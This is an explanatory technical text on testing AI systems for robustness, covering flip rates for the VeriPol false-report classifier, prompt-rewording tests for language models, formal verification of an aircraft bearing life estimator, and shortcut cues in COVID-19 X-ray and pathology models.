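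It isn't clear what the correct label for an altered report would be. A report is false if the robbery didn't happen, but nobody reported the robbery described in the altered version. The tester can only ask whether the change gave any reason to reach a different conclusion. One solution is to have a reader who hasn't seen the labels discard versions whose meaning has changed. Another is to use synonyms, typing errors or a second officer's account of the same statement, which are closer to the changes that occur in a police station. Random replacement is still a useful extra check, since it may reveal a trigger word that nobody thought to list.

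The balanced sample ensures the test covers both kinds of report, but it distorts the overall flip rate. If the label changes for 2% of genuine reports and 8% of false ones, the flip rate in a balanced sample is 5%. At a police station where only 4% of reports are false, about the share that Spanish police proved false in 2015, the rate is 2.2%. The provider should therefore report the two rates separately, especially as AESIA considers one kind of error much worse than the other.

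### From a count of flips to a pass or fail

Suppose a tester takes 300 independent reports, makes one altered version of each and finds that six labels change. The flip rate in the sample is 2%, but another 300 reports might produce three flips or ten. The tester can allow for this by calculating an upper bound for the true flip rate. If the true rate were 3.9%, a sample of 300 would contain six or fewer flips only about 5% of the time. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3.9%.

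If the threshold applies to this upper bound, the system passes at 5% and fails at 3%, even though its observed rate is below both. Failing at 3% means only that 300 reports were too few to rule out a true rate above 3%.

| Flips in 300 reports | Observed flip rate | 95% upper bound | Threshold of 5% | Threshold of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | 1% | 2.6% | Pass | Pass |
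| 6 | 2% | 3.9% | Pass | Fail |
| 9 | 3% | 5.2% | Fail | Fail |

The first row gives the same bound as the 300 image rotations that never changed the label. Under the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the flip rate is about 3/*n* when a tester sees no flips in *n* independent reports. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 reports without a flip, but VeriPol's researchers had only 1,122 reports in total.

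Splitting the sample by type of report weakens the evidence further. If 150 of the 300 reports are genuine and all six flips occur among them, the flip rate for genuine reports is 4% and its upper bound is 7.7%. The system then fails both thresholds on the error that matters most. To get the table's precision for genuine reports, a provider needs 300 of them.

Testing 50 versions each of six reports also gives 300 results, but they aren't independent. A report whose probability is close to 50% may flip repeatedly, while one close to zero may never flip. A standard correction divides the number of results by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions per report and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same report. If *ρ* is 0.2, the 300 results are equivalent to only about 28 independent ones. With no flips, the upper bound would be about 10% instead of 1%. The tester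 can use extra versions to explore one report thoroughly, but learns little about other reports from them.

### Random changes and deliberate ones

As with the one-pixel image shifts, the answer depends on whether the tester estimates how often a random change alters the label (the *average case*) or searches for any permitted change that alters it (the *worst case*).

VeriPol's weights show how different the results of random and deliberate word replacement can be. If a genuine report mentions a bus and has a 20% probability of being false, replacing "bus" with a neutral word and two other words with "lawyer" and "day" raises the probability to about 51%, which changes the label. That is three replacements, and a 5% limit allows 20 in a 400-word report. Random replacement from a list of 10,000 words would make these three changes together about once in five million versions. Other combinations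 would also change the label, so the true flip rate is higher, but it could still be far too low for a sample of 300 to detect. Anyone with the table of weights could find these three changes in a few minutes.

A liar could use the same table in the other direction by mentioning a bus, a beard and a neighbour, which all count towards a report being true. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues note that their model shows how to get away with a false report. A worst-case search is the right test when complainants are trying to fool the system. For ordinary differences between officers' writing styles, the average flip rate is more informative, as long as the altered reports resemble what officers write.

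Some violations are too rare for a tester to estimate their probability by ordinary sampling. Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018) adapted *multi-level splitting* to this problem in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. This technique breaks one very unlikely event into a series of moderately unlikely ones and multiplies their probabilities.

Suppose a report starts with a 20% probability of being false. The tester generates 1,000 random versions and keeps the 100 with the highest probabilities, which might all be above 26%. She copies these until she has 1,000 again, then randomly changes each copy, rejecting any change that takes it below 26%. The top 100 of the new set might all be above 31%, which becomes the next minimum. She continues until the versions she keeps pass 50% and the label changes.

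If this takes six rounds and a tenth of the versions survive each one, the estimated chance that a random version changes the label is 0.1^6, or one in a million. With ordinary sampling, she would need about three million versions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed label. Splitting might take tens of thousands, depending on how many changes she makes in each round.

When a network can violate a property, a formal method may show only that the network can't be verified. Webb and colleagues point out that splitting has the advantage of also estimating how often violations occur. Their results matched those of formal verification on benchmark problems, and they also applied splitting to larger networks.

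To test a false-report classifier, the method needs a probability or similar score, because a label alone doesn't show whether a report is getting closer to a flip. The method can also miss a single trigger word that changes the label with no gradual rise in the score beforehand. The result also depends on how the tester draws the random changes. For example, drawing words from a list of legal terms would give VeriPol a higher flip rate than drawing them from a list of kitchen utensils.

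### Rewording the instructions for a language model

A provider building such a classifier today might well use a large language model, which takes as input both the report and a written instruction, or *prompt*. The tester can then perturb the prompt as well as the report. For example, the tester could write "Is this report false?" in one version and "Judge whether the complainant invented the robbery" in another.

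*RobustAlpacaEval*, an earlier benchmark by Cao and colleagues, compares a model's performance across equivalent prompts. According to the summary of its results in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), even strong models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families did substantially worse with the worst prompt, which was often hard to predict. The summary also links a model's confidence to its stability under rewording. VeriPol's arithmetic produces a similar pattern, since a report's classification is easiest to change when its probability is near 50%.

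Part of the effect may come from how researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They traced much of the apparent sensitivity to two scoring methods. One looks for an exact answer, so it can mark "this report is invented" wrong if the expected word was "false". The other ignores what the model writes and compares the probabilities it assigns to a fixed set of answers. Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust to prompt wording than researchers had believed.

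This is a good defence of the models, but not necessarily of a system built around one. If the police software also looks for the exact word "false", it will miss the flag when the model writes "invented". The police will then treat the complainant differently even though the model's judgement hasn't changed. The tester should therefore measure flips in the output that the police act on, and check separately whether the meaning of the model's answer changed. If it didn't, the provider can fix the problem by changing the software that reads the answer, without retraining the model.

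Random variation between runs can also inflate the flip rate. *JudgeSense* (2026) introduces 880 test items, each with two differently worded instructions, for language models that grade other models' text. It warns that a model can disagree with itself even when the prompt is identical, so disagreement between two wordings reflects both random variation and the change in wording. If labels differ in 4% of repeated runs and in 6% of reworded ones (invented figures), the wording may account for only about two percentage points. A tester needs to run the original prompt twice to measure the random variation.

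*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for language models that write peer reviews of scientific papers, includes this comparison. Its researchers scored reviews of 30 papers from six types of reviewer, repeated the scoring with the same prompts, and then tried two altered versions of the prompts. In the first, they paraphrased the prompts without changing the content. On the score that depended most on the prompt, only one of the 15 pairs of reviewer types swapped places in the ranking (a rank correlation of 0.867), and that pair's scores weren't clearly different under the original prompts anyway. This is reassuring for someone comparing reviewers, but less so for a police force, because individual scores can change while the ranking stays the same.

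In the second version, the researchers removed all the examples from the prompts, and the same score rose for every reviewer type, by 0.054 to 0.170. The examples had shown the model how to use the scoring scale, so removing them changed the task as well as the wording. Editing the examples in a classifier's prompt likewise creates a new version of the system, so the provider needs to measure both its accuracy and its flip rate again.

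## Sensitivity: predicting when a machine part will wear out

Mechanics often service aircraft parts at fixed intervals, whether or not the parts are worn. A program that estimates a part's *remaining useful life* from sensor readings would let them replace the part based on its condition. The estimate is a number, such as 400 flight hours, so the natural test is a sensitivity criterion, which limits how much the estimate may change when the readings vary.

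The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace used this kind of criterion in their April 2023 study, ForMuLA ("Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance"). They studied a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for maintenance staff on the ground. They wanted to know whether mathematical proofs could supply some of the evidence that certification requires.

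The usual tests for aviation software are little help with neural networks. Engineers normally check that their tests exercise all of the code, but Cofer (2023) points out in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a neural network reaches 100% coverage too easily for the figure to mean much. Almost any input runs through the same additions and multiplications. Engineers also cannot trace a single learned number back to a requirement, as they can with a line of ordinary code.

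### The estimator and its requirements

Collins also contributed the estimator to an annual contest between programs that verify neural networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe three versions of the estimator, all convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the data to pick out patterns. They have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters (learned numbers) and take between 400 and 800 input values, which are sensor measurements from several successive moments. For example, 20 signals recorded at 20 moments would make 400 values.

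The contest includes three kinds of requirement for the estimator, and each makes sense in light of what the estimator is for:

- **Robustness.** A few noisy readings shouldn't upset the maintenance plan. The tester changes between 2 and 16 input values by 5% to 40% and limits how far the estimate may move.
- **Monotonicity.** A worn bearing doesn't repair itself, so readings that shift towards more wear shouldn't produce a longer estimate. The shifts here are between 5% and 20%.
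- **If-then rules.** If the readings lie within certain ranges, the estimate must lie within an expected range too.

The first of these is a sensitivity criterion, although the Collins engineers call it "stability". In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) note that this meaning is specific to their field and differs from the one in control theory. In his slides, Cofer uses "stability" for small disturbances around the training data, "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the domain, and "generalisation" for inputs that fall between the training examples. A provider who reports a "stability" result to an aviation authority should therefore write out the property in full.

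### The criterion in symbols

A sensitivity criterion needs two numbers. Epsilon (ε) is the largest change in any input that the tester considers, and delta (δ) is the largest change in the output that she accepts. For a normal input *x*, a changed input *x′* and a program *f*, the criterion is:

If no input value changes by more than ε, then |*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ δ.

In the bearing case, the provider might require that a change of up to 5% in the readings moves the estimate by no more than 10 hours (both figures are invented). The letters can be confusing because the competition uses "delta" for the change to the *input*.

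The criterion is closely related to the *Lipschitz constant*, which limits how steep a function is. If a program has a Lipschitz constant of *L*, its output never changes by more than *L* times the largest change in any input. For example, if an estimator has a constant of 2 hours per percentage point, its estimate changes by at most 10 hours when no reading changes by more than 5 points. So if a tester can show that *L* × ε is no greater than δ, the program meets the criterion.

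An estimator can meet the 10-hour limit without having a finite Lipschitz constant, because such a constant also limits the response to changes much smaller than ε. One example is an estimator whose output is flat except for a sudden 8-hour drop when a reading passes some value. A mechanic planning next month's work can probably ignore the drop, but a controller that adjusts a valve many times a second might start to oscillate around it.

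Both ideas require a meaningful distance between two outputs, which exists for 400 hours and 390 hours but not for "car" and "truck". A flip rate for the bearing estimator would count a change of one minute the same as a change of 300 hours.

### Where the limits come from

In AESIA's insulin-pump example, the dose limit comes from the manufacturer, outside the AI system. The provider can work out δ from the gap between the normal dose and that limit, while ε depends on how large the glucose sensor's error can be.

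Suppose that the sensor reads 10 millimoles per litre, the program recommends 2.0 units of insulin, and the manufacturer's limit at that reading is 2.5 units. The dose may then rise by 0.5 units. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.5 millimoles and the program adds 0.8 units for each extra millimole, a sensor error raises the dose by at most 0.4 units, and the pump passes. With a cheaper sensor that can be wrong by a full millimole, the same program could add 0.8 units and would fail. (All of these figures are invented.)

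A single δ may not be enough for the whole domain. If the program recommends 2.3 units at another reading and the limit is still 2.5, the dose can rise by only 0.2 units, and even the better sensor is not good enough. The provider could apply the smallest δ everywhere, but that might make the pump needlessly sluggish. An if-then rule that states the maximum dose for each range of readings is usually simpler.

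The limits in the two directions can also differ. Too much insulin can make blood sugar dangerously low within hours, while slightly too little does harm more slowly. Similarly, overestimating a bearing's remaining life can leave a failing bearing in service, while underestimating it wastes some of a good bearing's life. A provider might therefore let noise shorten the estimate by up to 30 hours but lengthen it by at most 10.

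### A proof by hand

Even if each of 400 readings could only go up or down by 5%, a tester would face about 10^120 combinations. A formal method covers the whole set of inputs at once, and for a very small network a reader can follow the calculation by hand.

This one has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and calculates its output *y* in two steps:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

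*y* = *h*₂ − *h*₁

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If the normal inputs are *x*₁ = 1.0 and *x*₂ = 0.5, then *h*₁ is 0.5, *h*₂ is 1.5 and *y* is 1.0. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.3, the tester has to show that *y* stays between 0.7 and 1.3 whenever *x*₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and *x*₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

The simplest method replaces each number with an interval:

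1. *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, so *h*₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
2. *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and at most 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7, so *h*₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7.
3. *y* is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

That range is wider than the permitted one, so the method can't prove the property, but it hasn't found a violation either. To reach 1.4, the network would need *h*₂ = 1.7, which requires *x*₁ = 1.1, and *h*₁ = 0.3, which requires *x*₁ = 0.9, and no input can meet both conditions. The interval method misses this because, after the first step, it treats *h*₁ and *h*₂ as independent even though both depend on the same *x*₁.

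The exact range of *y* is easy to find here because both ReLU units always receive positive numbers and leave them unchanged. This gives *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which ranges from 0.8 to 1.2. The property therefore holds, with 0.1 to spare on each side.

Lipschitz constants give the same two answers. Since *y* = 2*x*₂ in this region, the true constant is 2, and an ε of 0.1 moves *y* by at most 0.2. A quick estimate multiplies the steepest possible response of each step, which is 2 for both. The result is a constant of 4 and a movement of up to 0.4, the same overestimate as the intervals.

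### Proof, counterexample or no answer

The interval calculation is a basic form of *abstract interpretation*, which runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. The sets must contain every output the program can produce, but may contain others. More elaborate versions use shapes called zonotopes or star sets, which keep track of quantities that share an input. A zonotope would have given the exact range here, because *x*₁ would have cancelled out.

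Zonotopes lose some precision when the input to a ReLU unit could be either positive or negative. If *x*₂ could rise to 1.2, for example, *x*₁ − *x*₂ could have either sign, and the unit would sometimes pass its input on and sometimes return zero. A zonotope can't represent both cases exactly, so a slightly larger shape is used to cover them. The excess can build up from layer to layer until the final range is too wide to be useful.

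An *exact solver* avoids this by treating the two sides of each bend as separate cases, each a simple linear problem. But 300 units that might bend give up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Good solvers rule out most of these without examining each one, but the worst case still grows exponentially with the number of such units.

The strongest current tools combine the two approaches in a process called *branch and bound*. They start with a quick overestimate, and if it is inconclusive, they split the problem and try again on each part. In the small network, a tester could split *x*₁ into the ranges 0.9 to 1.0 and 1.0 to 1.1. The interval method then gives 0.7 to 1.3 for each half, which is just enough for a proof. Much of the skill in building a verifier is in choosing what to split. Splitting *x*₂ wouldn't have worked here, because the half from 0.4 to 0.5 gives 0.6 to 1.2.

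A method is *complete* if, given enough time, it always ends in a proof or a counterexample. An *incomplete* method may stop without an answer. The table shows how four methods deal with the original limit and with a stricter limit of 0.15, which the network breaks.

| Method | Range found for *y* | Limit of ±0.3 | Limit of ±0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.6 to 1.4 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
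| Intervals, with *x*₁ split in two | 0.7 to 1.3 | Proof | Inconclusive |
| Exact calculation | 0.8 to 1.2 | Proof | Counterexample |
| Trying the four corners | 0.8 to 1.2 | Inconclusive | Counterexample |

The counterexample is any input with *x*₂ = 0.6, where *y* reaches 1.2. Testing the corners finds it but can't prove the looser limit, since a network might break that limit between them. The interval method gives the same inconclusive answer for a true property and a false one, so a provider shouldn't record an inconclusive result as either a pass or a failure. Complete methods can also be inconclusive in practice, because testers stop them after a set time.

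### Results for the bearing estimator

Kirov and colleagues combined two of these techniques, using abstract interpretation to look for proofs and simulation-based search to look for counterexamples.

The competition results illustrate why the combination helps. The 2026 competition included 62 tasks on the three bearing networks, each pairing one network with one property. Seven verifiers settled every task, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Another tool, CORA, proved all 45 true properties but found none of the counterexamples. SobolBox, which mainly samples inputs and searches around the extremes, found all 17 counterexamples. It also reported one property as true, but it can't strictly prove that because it only estimates the output range from the points it has tried.

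Ladner and colleagues give totals for the three kinds of property together, so the 17 failures could include excessive sensitivity, estimates that rise with wear or broken if-then rules. Some of the failures may not be faults in the estimator. Some of the robustness properties involve changes of up to 40% in the readings, and a real change of that size in a bearing's vibration might well justify a much shorter estimate. The tester has to decide for each counterexample whether the network or the requirement is wrong.

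The 45 proofs are also limited in scope. The robustness properties change at most 16 of at least 400 input values, or at most 4%. They cover a brief glitch in a few measurements, but not an ageing sensor that always reads 5% too high. If such sensors are likely in service, the provider needs a separate property in which all the values from one sensor shift together.

### What EASA expects from such evidence

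The robustness and monotonicity properties are local, so each proof covers only the inputs near one point. Kirov and colleagues wanted to check global properties, but approximated them with local ones around the points in their test dataset. They left it to future work to show how good the approximation is.

This gap matters for certification. EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning, whose second issue dates from 2024, sets out what applicants should demonstrate. Certification research in 2026 still uses it as the reference. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the Concept Paper's objectives include evidence that a model is stable and robust across its entire *operational design domain*, the range of conditions the system is designed for, including edge cases. They also include measurable limits on how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data.

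*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) adds that EASA wants evidence that the domain has no safety gaps. The agency suggests, among other things, dividing the domain into small boxes and assessing the data and the model's stability in each. If each input is split into ten ranges, a system with three inputs has 1,000 boxes, and a verifier could check them all. The smallest bearing network has 400 inputs, so it would have 10^400 boxes, which is too many to check individually.

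Proofs around test points are still useful evidence, which is how ForMuLA presents them. EASA concluded that formal methods, supported by statistical methods, can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour under several of its key objectives. For instance, EASA and Collins used statistics to check the quality of the data. This check is important because the proofs are only as representative as the test points. Cofer also lists methods for finding the much smaller region where real sensor data falls. Most of the 10^400 boxes describe readings that no bearing could produce, so these methods would shrink the space that the proofs have to cover.

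EASA passed the results on to MLEAP, a larger research project with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The project looked for practical ways to meet the agency's objectives in speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones and visual inspection of aircraft. An industry standard for machine learning on aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, was still in development when Kirov described it in a 2026 talk, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*. For now, an applicant with local proofs has to argue that the results also hold in the rest of the domain.

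### How large a network can be

In 2023, EASA named the scalability of formal methods as the main challenge, and Cofer thought that complex networks, such as those that process images, couldn't yet meet the objectives for critical uses. Verifiers have since become much more capable. The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, over 500 times as many as the largest bearing network. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for VGG16, which cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

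But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The competition also includes two small vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as modern language models. They have about 70,000 parameters each, roughly 2,000 times fewer than VGG16, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 properties. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team also designed these tasks and had removed the properties that a simple method could prove.

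Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but some may be wrong, since ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition. The competition accepts a claimed proof as correct when no other tool finds a counterexample, and the designers of the transformer tasks had already removed the tasks for which they could find one. The remaining tasks would therefore be unlikely to expose more errors.

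Proofs get harder as the permitted change widens and as more units could cross the bend in their activation function. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers to be easy to verify, then used α,β-CROWN to try to prove or disprove 60,000 properties. After 1,000 seconds on each property, 2,994 (5%) were undecided. For the worst of the six networks, 14% were undecided.

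Some of the competing verifiers also made mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 incorrect answers, while α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, even though its developers had an AI model write the code over two months. The organisers include some problems with known answers to catch errors, and hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a provider who relies on a proof for a safety case should run a second, independent verifier. Seven tools agreed on the bearing results, so those results are fairly secure by this standard.

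### Rounding on different hardware

A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so even the order of operations can matter. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. AESIA warns that a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular machine, may rearrange or replace operations, lower the precision or change how numbers are rounded. A network can therefore behave slightly differently on the aircraft or the pump than it did on the developer's computer.

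How much this matters depends on the margin. In the small network above, the exact range stops 0.1 short of the limits of 0.7 and 1.3. Suppose the new hardware stores *h*₁ and *h*₂ as 8-bit numbers between 0 and 2. Neighbouring values are then about 0.008 apart, so rounding moves *h*₁ and *h*₂ by at most 0.004 each and *y* by at most 0.008, and the property still holds. With 4-bit numbers, neighbouring values are about 0.13 apart and *y* could move by up to 0.13. That exceeds the margin, so the old proof no longer guarantees the property. If δ had been 0.2, there would have been no margin, and any rounding would have required a new check.

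The competition organisers had to deal with this problem too. In earlier years they allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they recalculated each output with a fixed version of the same software. If a counterexample broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the result couldn't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that verdicts on cases very close to the limit can still depend on the details of the calculation.

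AESIA recommends making the validation and production environments identical, for example by packaging the software with everything it needs to run. This works well on servers but is harder on an embedded device, which may have a different kind of chip. The outline of the aviation standard that Cofer presented in 2023 includes a separate step in which the developer shows that the version on the target hardware keeps the trained model's properties. The provider can either verify the final, rounded network or prove a stricter limit before rounding, such as 9.5 hours instead of 10, and show that rounding adds no more than the difference.

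### When low sensitivity is a fault

An estimator that always outputs "400 hours" would let bearings fail without warning, yet it passes any sensitivity test, with a δ of zero. It also passes the monotonicity test, because its estimate never rises as the bearing wears. Of the three kinds of requirement for the Collins estimator, only the if-then rules are likely to exclude such an estimator. For example, a constant estimate of 400 hours breaks a rule that severe vibration must give an estimate below 50 hours.

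Real networks don't usually ignore their inputs completely, but training them to resist disturbances can make them less responsive to their inputs. Kaulen trained an image classifier to withstand changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel value, and it classified 83.5% of ordinary images correctly. The same design, trained on the same dataset to withstand changes of 8 levels, classified 57.2% correctly. A provider who chooses a larger ε than the real noise requires may end up with a less accurate system.

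As with the insulin pump, the provider can require a minimum response as well as a maximum, but the two may conflict. Suppose the estimate must move by at most 10 hours when all the readings change by up to 5 percentage points, and must fall by at least 50 hours when they all shift by 20 points towards more wear. No estimator can meet both requirements throughout its domain, because a shift of 20 points equals four shifts of 5 points, which can move the estimate by at most 40 hours in total.

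One solution is to separate noise from wear by how many readings change. If the 10-hour maximum applies only when up to 16 of the 400 readings change, as in the Collins properties, shifting all 400 by 20 points takes at least 100 such steps. The estimate can then move by up to 1,000 hours, far more than the required fall of 50.

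## Relevance: medical image models that rely on the wrong cue

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and found that most of the networks' performance came from cues other than signs of the disease (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Such a network can give the right answer for the wrong reason, and it may still be stable when a tester adds noise to the image. A relevance criterion is meant to detect this problem by checking which inputs most influence the network's output.

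Few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available, so developers took positive and negative images from different places. In DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset, the positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, and the negative images came from 112,120 X-rays taken at a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the typeface of a label, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Joseph Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that this lets a system "learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

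Networks trained on either dataset did well on new X-rays from the same sources and much worse on the other dataset. Those trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance on the second. The gap also appeared for networks trained on the second dataset, which had looked safer because all its images came from the region of Valencia in Spain. Simpler networks showed the same gap, and it remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

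To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps of the pixels that most influenced each result. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the letters that radiographers add to show left and right. They then swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image. In the negative image, the swap multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, only four had a larger effect.

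### Tissue slides that reveal their hospital

A version of this problem exists in pathology today. *Pathology foundation models* are large networks trained on huge collections of microscope images of tissue. They turn each small image, or tile, into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Developers then train simpler classifiers on the embeddings to detect cancer. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, and the embeddings record those differences along with the biology.

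De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 tiles. For each tile, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings. They divided the number of these neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same hospital. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. They also looked at tiles that a simple classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer type. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the tile's own hospital, compared with 20% expected by chance.

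The three researchers then helped build PathoROB, a larger benchmark published in June 2026. It covers about 100,000 tiles from 34 medical centres, according to BIFOLD, one of the Berlin institutions behind it. All 20 models tested had robustness deficits, and the hospital a tile came from could be predicted from their embeddings with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it came from a hospital whose tissue in the training data was mostly healthy.

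PathoROB has its own robustness index, which runs from 0 to 1. It counts only two types of neighbour: tiles with the same tissue class from a different hospital (*SO*) and tiles with a different class from the same hospital (*OS*).

Robustness index = *SO* / (*SO* + *OS*)

If a model's tiles have 30 neighbours of the first type and 10 of the second, the index is 0.75. The index leaves out neighbours that match on both factors or on neither, because they can't show which one made the tiles neighbours.

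*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) calculates the index for 20 models on lymph-node tiles from two Dutch hospitals. The scores ranged from 0.009 for Phikon to 0.842 for GenBio-PathFM. Yet a simple classifier using Phikon's embeddings told tumour from normal tissue with about 95% accuracy, so there was almost no sign of the problem in ordinary accuracy.

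The index also has weaknesses. It looked only at each tile's 11 nearest neighbours, and for every model, more than half of the tiles had no neighbour of either useful type, so different models were scored on different tiles. Grisi and colleagues instead score every tile by comparing its distance to the nearest *SO* tiles with its distance to the nearest *OS* tiles. Even for Virchow2, which had the joint-highest median score, 12.9% of tiles were no closer to the same tissue from the other hospital than to different tissue from their own.

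Extra training can reduce the problem. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, gave ten models extra training and raised their average index from 0.72 to 0.87. The researchers work for Waiv, which released two of the improved models, but the extra training used no images from the five hospitals in the lymph-node data, so the test was fair in at least that respect. The gains were uneven, and Phikon's index on those data rose only from 0.011 to 0.244. Building bigger models looks less promising. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that mid-sized models were about as resilient as larger ones, or more so.

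### The criterion in numbers

To apply a relevance criterion, a tester ranks the inputs by their effect on the output and compares the result with the expected ranking. AESIA lets either a human operator or a previously validated reference supply the expected ranking. For the X-ray network, a radiologist might state in advance that findings in the lungs should rank first and that hospital markers should have no effect.

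Suppose a network scores each X-ray for COVID-19 from 0 to 1. One image contains a lung finding *L*, such as a cloudy patch, and a hospital marker *M*. The score is 0.1 with neither, 0.3 with only *L*, 0.7 with only *M* and 0.9 with both. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, divides the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 between the two inputs. To calculate it, we add the inputs in every possible order and average how much each one raises the score.

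| Order | Contribution of *L* | Contribution of *M* |
|---|---|---|
| *L* first, then *M* | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| *M* first, then *L* | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The network fails the relevance test because the marker comes first. Its answer may still be right, since the patient may well have COVID-19. But a patient with the same lungs at a hospital that doesn't use the marker would score 0.3, so a network with a cut-off of 0.5 would miss the disease.

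Checking only the ranking is a lenient test. If *L* had received 0.41 and *M* 0.39, the lung finding would have ranked first even though the marker supplied nearly half of the score. A tester can also limit *M*'s share of the total, for example to 5%, and the 75% share here would fail.

With two inputs, the tester needs four scores. Each extra input doubles that number, so an X-ray divided into 20 regions requires over a million. Testers therefore usually rely on approximations or methods that require less computation.

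### Occlusion and gradients

*Occlusion* means covering part of the image and measuring how much the score changes. In the example, covering the marker lowers the score by 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3, and covering the lung finding lowers it by 0.2. These drops happen to equal the Shapley values.

*Gradient attribution* calculates how quickly the score changes when each pixel changes very slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) illustrates this with the function *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, whose gradients are the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. The method is popular for images because a computer can calculate the gradients for every pixel in one pass.

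The methods can disagree. Suppose a second network scores 0.1 with neither cue and 0.9 with *L*, *M* or both. When both are present, covering either one doesn't change the score, so occlusion gives both a value of zero, while the Shapley calculation gives each 0.4. The gradients may also be close to zero, because the score is already at its maximum. A tester who used only occlusion would conclude that the marker didn't matter, although it is enough on its own to produce a diagnosis.

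DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, which deals with the ceiling by adding up the gradients as a reference image gradually turns into the X-ray. The result depends on the choice of reference image. They used X-rays without COVID-19 from the training data, then recomputed several maps with references from the other dataset and got similar results. A provider should set the attribution method and the reference image before the test, as it does the metric and the threshold.

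### Heat maps that ignore the network

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so a heat map that explains the network should change a great deal if a tester replaces those weights with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced this test, and some popular heat-map methods failed it. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), guided backpropagation gave similar maps even after every layer had random weights, while maps from plain gradients changed substantially. A map that mostly traces the outline of the lungs will look sensible to a radiologist regardless of what the network has learned.

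Newer methods can have the same problem. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested one called SplitLRP on an image classifier. Randomizing the weights of three layers hardly changed the ranking of the pixels, with a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the old and new maps.

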